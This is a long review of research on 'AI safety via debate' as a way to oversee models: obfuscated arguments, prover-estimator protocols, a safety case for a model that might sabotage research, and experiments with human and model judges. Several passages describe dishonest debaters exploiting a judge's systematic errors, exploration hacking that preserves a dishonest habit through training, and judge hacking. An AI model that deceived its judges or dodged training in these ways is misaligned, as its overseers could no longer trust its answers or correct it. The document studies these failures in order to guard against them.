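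Some lies were particularly easy to pass off, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels that formed part of the digit. The honest debater couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have had a line. So the rules of a debate can make some lies hard to refute, even for a very strong opponent.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

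In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) used people as stand-ins for advanced models. One debater honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and the researchers looked for dishonest strategies that reliably won. Beth Barnes described one such strategy, the obfuscated argument, the same year, and it has since been the main objection to debate.

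In the prime-counting game, Bob won because he could tell which half of each range contained the lie. Suppose Alice instead supports a false conclusion with 1,000 claims that together imply it. At least one claim must be false, but finding it may take more computation than either debater has. If only one is false and Bob picks a claim at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If he picks any other claim, he disputes something true and the judge sides with Alice.

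If Bob says that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge can't give this objection any weight, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument with 1,000 parts. Alice may not know where the flaw is either. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) mentions a debater who splits a simple arithmetic claim into claims about discrete logarithms, which can be far harder to compute than the original sum.

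Obfuscated arguments contradict the proposal's central claim, because they make lying easier than refuting the lie. They would also spoil the training signal, because a model that won with them would learn to write long, intricate arguments that nobody can check.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, respond by restricting the kind of argument debaters can make. If a model needs T steps to solve a problem when it doesn't have to convince anyone, the honest debater in their protocols needs only about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

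One debater writes out the whole procedure, the other disputes a single step, and people judge that step. An honest debater can find a wrong step because it can carry out the same procedure. With a long legal contract, for example, a person might read a few disputed sentences instead of the whole document. The method also works when human judgements are partly random, as long as the debaters can predict them well.

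An appendix to the 2023 version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains why this matters for training. If a debater's reward is its probability of winning, the side with the correct answer always has a computationally feasible strategy that gives it a higher reward than its opponent. Self-play should then favour correct answers, provided it finds that strategy.

These guarantees require reasoning that a model can write out completely, in steps that careful people could check given enough time. They don't cover an expert's hunch, for example.

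The same three researchers covered a wider class of arguments in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks the subclaim on which it predicts the estimator is most wrong, and the debate continues there until a person can judge what is left. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be badly wrong, and doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument.

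An estimator that can't tell which of the 1,000 claims is false could give each a probability of 99.9 percent. If it treats the claims as independent, it puts the chance that all of them are true at only 37 percent, so Alice hasn't established her conclusion. She gains little by choosing one of the true claims, because the estimator's probability for it was nearly right.

But an estimator could give the same probabilities to 1,000 true claims, and then an honest Alice couldn't prove her case either. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts don't change the verdict on the overall claim. It also assumes that a manageable number of splits produces claims people can judge, and that the estimator gives the best possible response to the prover's strategy.

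In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out two further weaknesses. First, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Second, although the estimator can beat any particular dishonest prover, its winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what that prover does.

Their own protocol requires the same stability but drops the probabilities. Bob can either choose a subclaim to dispute or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds, his chance of catching a lie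 is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1 in 4.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object to the argument itself.

The researchers measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If an argument has d levels of subclaims, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would give him a 95 percent chance of catching it. If every claim rested on 99 others, the full three-level tree would have 970,299 endpoints.

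This protocol guarantees that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li, Xun and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't trained any models. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about human judgement is the verdicts people give. Further progress would therefore require assumptions about how people judge.

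The stability requirement excludes many arguments. A proof that needs every one of its 1,000 lemmas, for example, is as sensitive to errors as an argument can be. The requirement suits subjects in which many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, and in which a conclusion that depends on one uncertain judgement should be doubted anyway.

### From a protocol to a safety case

A safety case is an argument that a particular AI system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for a model that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They argue that a model trained to be very good at debate will be mostly honest, that continued training can keep it honest during deployment, and that the setting can tolerate occasional errors. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate.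 A developer would have to supply the evidence for each step.

The first step is hard to achieve through training because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model tries. A model could therefore preserve a dishonest habit by never trying the honest strategy that would earn more reward. This is called exploration hacking, and the sketch needs a guarantee against it. According to *Can we trust the judge?*, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding one debater fixed while training the other to find flaws in its answers.

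Irving and colleagues had already described another way training could fail. Two debaters might become honest and then, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One could return to lying and win for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles, but no theory guarantees that it will.

Unstable arguments are less of a problem for the safety case, because the protocol gives no answer when an argument isn't stable. This makes the model less useful but not dishonest.

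### Training small models on prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou, two students at Harvard, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate and presented the results at a 2026 AAAI symposium. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with about a billion parameters. When a debate reached its last subclaim, a stronger model (GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) checked it several times and took a majority vote.

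The estimator was trained to minimize the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability it gave a subclaim and y is 1 if the subclaim was true and 0 if it was false. An estimator that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The prover was trained with GRPO and rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. The estimator was updated in every round and the prover in one round in five, or at most 20 times.

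Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent throughout, even though it could read the passage.

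Guan and Hou match these failures to four assumptions in the theory: a well-calibrated estimator, stable arguments, debaters that respond well to each other, and a reliable judge. They conclude that the game's incentives don't translate into something gradient-based training can learn, and that small scale isn't the only cause of the failures.

The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment can't show where successful training would lead. Nor can the prover have learned to exploit the estimator, although the paper's abstract suggests it did. Guan and Hou also list small models and shallow debates among the study's limitations, and they never tested obfuscated arguments. In 2026, other developers have trained models on simpler kinds of debate, including Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*,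 and those models did learn.

The experiment is more informative about the prerequisites for joint training. If a model can't split a claim into relevant parts, the estimator has nothing useful to estimate, and the rewards become mostly noise. Guan and Hou sensibly propose to improve the judge's reliability and the quality of the subclaims before training the two models together.

### How much judging debate needs

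Even if training works, people still have to judge some of the debates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation of m steps, and Bob names one step that he disputes. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three more bits: Alice's result for that step and the two inputs it used. The total is

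log₂ m + 3

so a computation with a trillion steps requires about 43 bits. The researchers prove that the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. Letting the judge read at random would hardly reduce it.

They estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is closer to the minimum than to the typical number. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge needs at least log₂ 1,000,000 queries, or about 20, and a long computation takes more, as in the trillion-step example.

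The calculation also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as the 2018 theorem does. Reading a single bit is much easier than deciding whether a contract clause is fair, so 20 queries may not mean 20 quick human decisions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave both debaters with limited computing power and judgements about human values as open problems.

### Errors that a debater can aim for

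When a verdict depends on so few judgements, one mistake can decide it. The developer can manage random mistakes by repeating the judgement and taking the majority answer. A systematic mistake, which the judge makes every time, is more dangerous because a debater can steer the debate towards it.

In the prime-counting game, a judge who believed that 15 was prime would have given Alice the win. She could have planned for this by adding one to her total and placing the extra prime at 15. Bob could have followed the lie correctly through every round and still lost, even if the judge was right about the other 15 numbers.

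Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, discuss a theoretical paper on this problem by Voudouris, Witte and Akata. Voudouris and colleagues show that judges' systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, in which debaters keep splitting claims into smaller ones. They therefore argue that judges must be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach, and propose diverse juries as a possible defence.

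People do seem to make errors of this kind, since manipulative rewriting swayed the human judges in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates. But none of the four kinds of rewriting had a statistically significant effect on its own, so the study doesn't show which weakness a debater should exploit.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among judges and giving better judges more weight. As with votes among models, a jury helps only if its members make different mistakes, because a majority can't correct a misconception they all share.

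Carro and colleagues tested both ideas. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and 507 people served as judges across five experiments. When groups of people voted, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Panels of language models didn't improve significantly under any voting or discussion method, and seven judges did no better than three.

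Discussion among copies of the same model tended to favour the wrong answer. In panels of three, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 percent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, where lone judges gave up the right answer 18.7 percent of the time and corrected the wrong one 25.8 percent of the time. Because these panels varied both the models and the personas, either could be responsible for the reversal.

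The debaters in these experiments argued claims the researchers fixed in advance, and could not learn what a particular jury tended to get wrong. The experiments therefore measured a jury's average accuracy. Testing Voudouris and colleagues' worst case would require debaters trained to beat the jury.

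## Debaters trained to win on a text the judge cannot see

The first language models trained to win debates argued about passages, mostly science-fiction stories, that the judge couldn't read. The passages came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Guan and Hou later used. Researchers had already held debates on QuALITY between people and between models not trained to debate, and got conflicting results on whether debate helped the judge.

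### Why experimenters hide the text

An experiment on oversight needs debaters who know more than the judge, and questions whose answers the experimenter knows. Hiding a story from the judge meets both needs, even if the judge and the debaters are copies of the same model.

QuALITY's questions are hard to answer by skimming. Its creators tested them by giving some readers 45 seconds with the passage and others unlimited time. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly and most timed readers got wrong. They paired each right answer with the wrong one that readers had found most plausible. The stories average about 7,000 tokens. Most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges were unlikely to know them.

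Long stories also help a dishonest debater, because they usually contain a few lines that make the wrong answer look plausible. On exam questions, by contrast, where Khan and colleagues had found little benefit from debate, models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer.

A judge who can't read the story needs protection against invented evidence. Khan and colleagues had debaters mark their quotations, used a program to label a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Model judges were less accurate without this system, and most accurate when debaters could quote but not argue. Much of the debates' benefit therefore came from the evidence they brought out, and the argument around it helped the dishonest side.

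### Debates between people and between untrained models

Two experiments found that arguments didn't help people choose the right answer. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for both answers and to support each argument with up to three short extracts. Judges did best when they saw the extracts without the arguments. The same team added a rebuttal to each argument in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with extracts alone and 72.2 percent when they also saw arguments and rebuttals, a difference that wasn't significant.

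Neither experiment hid the passage completely. Judges could search it for 90 seconds in the first experiment and for up to five minutes in the second. The comparison condition also included the quotations, which Khan and colleagues later found to be the most useful part of a debate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges and found a benefit from debate. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. The table gives the judges' accuracy in this study and in Khan and colleagues', with consultants defending the wrong answer half the time.

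| Debaters or consultants | Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

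The difference between 74 and 84 percent is only just significant (p = 0.04), but Michael and colleagues' analysis of mistakes suggests how an opponent helped. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, often by quoting selectively. In 52 percent of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the important evidence out of the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

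As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges rejected its answer 87 percent of the time when it was wrong and accepted it 74 percent of the time when it was right. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. In its debates, 35 percent of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent in debates between people.

Michael and colleagues also scored each judge with the formula

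log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who answered "50 percent" immediately would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. The average judge in those conditions would have scored better by guessing at the start, which Michael and colleagues attribute to the penalty for extra rounds.

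Khan and colleagues got better results from model debaters by selecting their speeches. For each speech, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts. Another copy, which hadn't read the story, saw each draft next to a one-line dummy reply and estimated how likely it was to choose the draft's side. The draft with the highest estimate went into the debate. As selection made debaters more persuasive, their advantage when defending the right answer grew. The judge's accuracy rose less clearly when a different model chose the drafts.

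Human judges still gave the wrong verdict in 12 percent of these debates. In two-thirds of those cases, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, which training could plausibly fix.

### Early attempts at training

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on human debates from Michael and colleagues, which made it a better debater, though it still ranked below Claude 2.0. The model's context window was too short for the stories, so the researchers cut them during training and tested the model on shorter magazine articles. They concluded that the gain was modest and that stronger models with longer context windows might do better.

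Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes Anthropic's attempt to train debaters with reinforcement learning. Versions of Claude 2 wrote one opening statement for each answer without seeing the opposing statement. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the judge's score for the other answer. The debaters learned to beat earlier versions of themselves.

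In some runs, the judge learned from the right answers while the debaters trained. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, while a judge that saw only the questions stayed at about 67 percent. A given judge wasn't clearly more accurate with stronger debaters, so most of the improvement seems to have come from training the judge.

### How Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters

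Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find that training debaters to win made a fixed judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They used a long-context version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

The model first learned by imitating 2,574 debate speeches. People wrote 564 of them, in 97 of Michael and colleagues' debates. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the other 2,010, with best-of-32 selection, in 335 of Khan and colleagues' debates. Each of those 335 debates had three rounds of two speeches, which accounts for all 2,010. The model therefore imitated both debaters in every one of them, including those who lost or defended wrong answers. Another 1,716 examples of ordinary requests and responses helped it keep its ability to follow instructions.

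Arnesen and colleagues print sample debates from before and after imitation training. In one example, the debaters argue over whether a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend "to live with him for awhile" or "to marry him forever". The original Llama opened with "Ladies and gentlemen", quoted nothing and confused the man with a spy. After imitation training, one debater quoted the man's rehearsed line, "Will you be provisionally mine?" The opponent quoted his private admission of a deeper love, and the first debater rebutted this by replying that a private thought isn't a proposal. Both debaters then repeated the same few sentences until they reached the length limit.

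The second stage was preference training through self-play. Each debate had two turns, and both debaters wrote at the same time. In every practice debate, one debater was the learner. It wrote two openings, then two second speeches for each opening. This produced four complete transcripts for the judge and three pairs of speeches to compare.

A speech's score is the judge's average confidence in the learner's answer over the transcripts that contain it. Suppose the judge's confidence is 70 and 50 percent in the two debates that start with opening X, and 40 and 30 percent in the two that start with opening Y. X then scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.35. Ordinary DPO would record only that X was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by training the model towards a preference for X of

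1 / (1 + e^(−γ(0.60 − 0.35)))

With the paper's setting of γ = 7, the target is about 0.85. If the scores had differed by only 0.01, the target would have been 0.52, and the model would have learned almost nothing from the pair. In a preliminary comparison, this method produced better debaters than ordinary DPO.

The researchers collected 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, trained the model, and used it to generate another 7,512 pairs. They then trained the imitation model again on both sets. A debater received the same reward for winning whether its answer was right or wrong.

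### A judge that doesn't believe everyone

The judge's confidence was the reward, so the judge had to be calibrated, meaning that it should be right in, for example, 70 percent of the cases where it reports 70 percent confidence. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and it sided with consultants 72 percent of the time, although only half of them were right. Arnesen and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with its strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time. A judge that nearly always agrees with consultants is right about half the time, which helps explain the 54 percent for consultancy in the earlier table.

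Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. About a tenth of those verdicts were wrong, but the resulting judge was more accurate and much better calibrated than the original. It never trained on transcripts from the Llama debaters.

They also made it harder for debate to outperform consultancy. Besides ordinary consultancy, which they call single, they tested double consultancy and a new version, ensembled consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. All three versions used the same consultant model, trained to win at single consultancy.

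The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over successive versions of the model. The harder questions are the third of questions where the imitation-trained debater picked the wrong answer when it could choose a side.

| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
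| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides. Double consultancy did as well as debate on the easier questions, but debate was ahead by 3.7 points on the harder ones, which are more like the questions oversight is meant for.

### What training changed

Preference training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 percent. The trained debater beat the imitation-trained model 82.5 percent of the time. When two copies debated each other, the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), or about 17 more correct verdicts. Accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both easier and harder questions.

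The p-value doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. But Arnesen and colleagues also trained a separate model for single-turn debates, and there too the judge became more accurate as the debater improved. This makes it less likely that the gain came from one lucky run.

Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but judge accuracy didn't change detectably. The judge sided with the consultant 36 percent of the time before preference training and about half the time after it. Since half the consultants were right, a well-calibrated judge should side with them about half the time. Training may therefore have done little more than overcome the judge's initial distrust of a small model's writing. Khan and colleagues' judge, which became less accurate as consultants improved, was much more likely to agree with them.

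### Whether the arguments became better

Arnesen and colleagues also argue, based on a count of quotations, that debate training taught the model to write stronger and more informative arguments. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words than those of the imitation-trained model, while the consultant's contained 70 percent fewer. By the end, 98 percent of what the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first.

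More quotation doesn't prove that an argument is better, though it should help a judge who can't read the story. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters did (402 characters against 362), yet judges were less accurate after consultancies. The fall in the trained consultant's quotations is barely significant, and a change of format may explain part of it. In one printed example, the trained consultant put lines from the story in ordinary quotation marks instead of the tags that the checking program recognises. If the count covered only tagged text, it would have missed these lines.

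Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the judge used in training had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. What the debaters learned worked on both judges, while some of what the consultants learned seems to have worked only on the judge used in training. This is better evidence than the word counts that debate training discourages judge hacking, though the two judges are models from the same company and may share some weaknesses.

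The sample debates show real improvement but also new faults. In the story about the proposal, the fully trained debater opened with a much more useful quotation. In it, the man says he is "temporarily" in love and wants to share his life "for a while", which nearly settles the question. In a debate about how often two characters meet, the fully trained debater quoted a separate passage for each of two meetings, while the imitation-trained debater had supported the second with an irrelevant line.

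But the same trained model still repeated itself, and it added quotations that proved nothing, such as a long passage about kicking a lift door. In the proposal debate, one debater accused the other of using a quotation that wasn't in the story, then gave the identical quotation as the correct version. The checking program had verified it both times. A judge can tell that this accusation is false by comparing the two speeches, but a model that learned to make such accusations would be a bad source of argumentative text. The samples come from only two questions, so it isn't clear how common these faults are.

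### What the opponent contributed

In the original proposal, debate works because each side exposes the other's mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of this, since their judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues' model judges also did best after one or two rounds. Either the rebuttals were too weak to help, or the judge didn't make use of them.

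Having an opponent during training still seems to have mattered. To the judge, a one-turn debate looks the same as a double consultancy, with one speech for each side, each written without access to the other. The only difference between the speeches is how the models that wrote them were trained. At the start of preference training, judges were equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant.

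This is probably because the judge scored each debater's speech next to a rival's. An unsupported claim looks weaker beside a speech full of verified quotations, so the debater has to find evidence. A consultant with no rival can succeed by repeating itself. If this is right, a developer could get much of the benefit by having a judge compare two independent arguments, without running a back-and-forth debate. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would hold for essays on questions where both sides have plenty of evidence, such as whether organ donation should be mandatory.

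### Limits of the hidden-story experiments

The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they could read the story. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was otherwise much more capable than the 8-billion-parameter debater model. The experiment therefore tests whether a capable judge can use evidence from a less capable model that has read the story. Google DeepMind's 2026 reinforcement-learning experiments come closer to the different problem of supervising a model that reasons better than the judge.

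All these results also come from one dataset and depend on a program that can confirm quotations. Many questions have no text like the story to check quotations against. Khan and colleagues warn that without verifiable evidence, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative plot. Two-turn debates about short stories leave little room for the obfuscated arguments that Barnes described, so the 4-point gain doesn't show that training would avoid them.

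The most important limit for training data is that half of the 15,024 preference pairs taught the model to defend a wrong answer more convincingly, because training drew equally on both sides of each question. This is reasonable for testing a judge, but it would be a strange way to train an assistant that people will rely on for answers.

Arnesen and colleagues also did not measure whether training made the debater better at finding the right answer. The imitation-trained model chose the right side 66 percent of the time, but they report no such figure for the fully trained model. Judge accuracy improved, but the debater might choose the right side no more often than before.

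### Starting from debates or from single arguments

InspireDebate, which Wang and colleagues built a year later, also combines imitation with preference training on self-debates. It differs mainly in starting from arguments that GPT-4o wrote without debating, rather than from debate transcripts.

| | Arnesen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First examples | Speeches from debates | Arguments by a single model |
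| Basis for preferences | A judge's confidence in the debater's side | Six ratings of the text |
| Questions | Have a right answer | Mostly open to dispute |
| Result of preference training | Judge accuracy up 4 points | InspireScore up from 0.598 to 0.678 |

Each study measures something the other leaves out. Wang and colleagues rate clarity, relevance and factual support directly, but without right answers to check against, they can't tell whether a better debater helps a judge find the truth. Arnesen and colleagues can test this, but they assess the arguments only by the judge's verdicts and the quotation counts. A debater that wins by citing one decisive line, for example, might score poorly for emotional appeal on InspireScore.

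Neither study compares the two kinds of starting material, so it's unclear whether debate transcripts are worth the extra cost. Transcripts should be most useful for teaching a model to reply to an opponent, which single arguments can't show. But Arnesen and colleagues' transcripts may not have contained many good replies. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 78 percent of the speeches, and when Michael and colleagues asked judges how well debaters had engaged with their opponents' arguments, an earlier version of GPT-4 scored 1.6 out of 5, and even human debaters scored only 2.5.

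## Whether debate helps a judge who sees everything

A developer who rewards a model according to a judge's verdicts needs debate to make those verdicts more accurate. Debaters who have read a story that the judge hasn't can do this just by quoting it, but a judge of code or a mathematical solution can usually see the whole problem and the proposed answer already.

### Mixed results once nothing is hidden

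Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. The four judge models ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters had read a passage that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

When a passage was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. Only GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro resemble a supervisor who is weaker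 than the debaters but can still follow an argument, and they gained little or nothing from the debates.

The debaters' skill also mattered much less on these tasks. Generating four versions of each speech and keeping the most persuasive one made no clear difference to the judges' accuracy. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* (2024) also found that more persuasive debaters did not make judges of mathematics more accurate. More persuasive debaters did improve accuracy in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiments, perhaps because those debaters had evidence the judges couldn't see.

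Kenton and colleagues also tested having a model argue for the answer it would choose itself. When the model argued alone, a setup called open consultancy, judges mostly accepted its choice, whether right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught many more wrong choices but also rejected more right ones. Adding the opponent left overall accuracy about the same or lower, because the model chose correctly on 84 percent of the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, so there were far more right choices to reject than wrong ones to catch.

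For training, it could still be worthwhile to reject more right answers in order to approve fewer wrong ones, since approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. But an opponent who must always object will attack good answers too. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their sides freely, even if they chose the same one.

### A critic that can approve the solution

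Elasky and colleagues adopted this suggestion. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported first results in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both participants were wrong, and the transcripts made them more likely to do so.

On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved solutions marked wrong far more often after a debate than after reading the solution alone. Errors in the answer key explain part of this result. Elasky and colleagues later had models audit the benchmark and found possible faults in 57 percent of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates from a range that included both ends. For 1 to 10 January, the correct answer is ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge approved, so the verdict was counted as an error.

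The May 2026 experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three sets of difficult mathematics problems.

In each experiment, a strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. Both then spoke in two more rounds. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

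The main measure is macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", precision P is how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it. Recall R is the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A judge that approves every solution gets a low macro-F1, but its accuracy may still be high when most solutions are right. On the puzzles that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted, such a judge would be right 60.8 percent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

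The table gives macro-F1 for three of the model pairs.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B judge | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B judge | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 judge | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
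| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B judge | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B judge | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |

Elasky and colleagues tested eight combinations of task and model pair, and debate beat consultancy in five. That count overstates the benefit of debate, because consultancy sometimes made the judge worse. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.064 more than consultancy but slightly less than a judge who read only the solution. A developer can leave the consultant out, so the judge who reads only the solution is the more useful comparison. Compared with that judge, full debate raised the score by at least 0.049 in four combinations. In the other four, it raised the score by no more than 0.010 or lowered it.

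Where debate helped, it produced much better labels. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7 percent of the programming problems. Based on the error rates Elasky and colleagues report, the judge approved about 61 percent of the wrong solutions after consultancy and 33 percent after debate. It rejected very few right ones in either case. If a developer rewarded every approved solution, about 19 percent of the rewards would go to wrong programs with consultancy and 11 percent with debate. With Claude Opus on the logic puzzles, the judge still approved nearly half of the wrong answers after a debate.

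### When the critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help the judge. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when reading the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of deferring to one of the speakers.

One programming problem illustrates both conditions. A program had to build a tree of n points in which the sizes of all the subtrees added up to a given total, or report that this was impossible. (A point's subtree is the point and everything below it.) The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the judge read only the program, it reran the examples from the problem statement, found no errors and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then worked through its own example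 of a three-point tree, which needs a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The program accepted a total of 3, so the judge rejected it.

The judge in the gpt-oss pair handled a similar objection badly. A program printed 4 for an input of zero when the correct answer was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge replied with a table that showed the program using a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge dismissed the critic and reported 99 percent confidence.

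To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge's verdict was right. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 91 percent of cases when a critic was present. No person verified these classifications, but modest errors wouldn't erase a difference this large.

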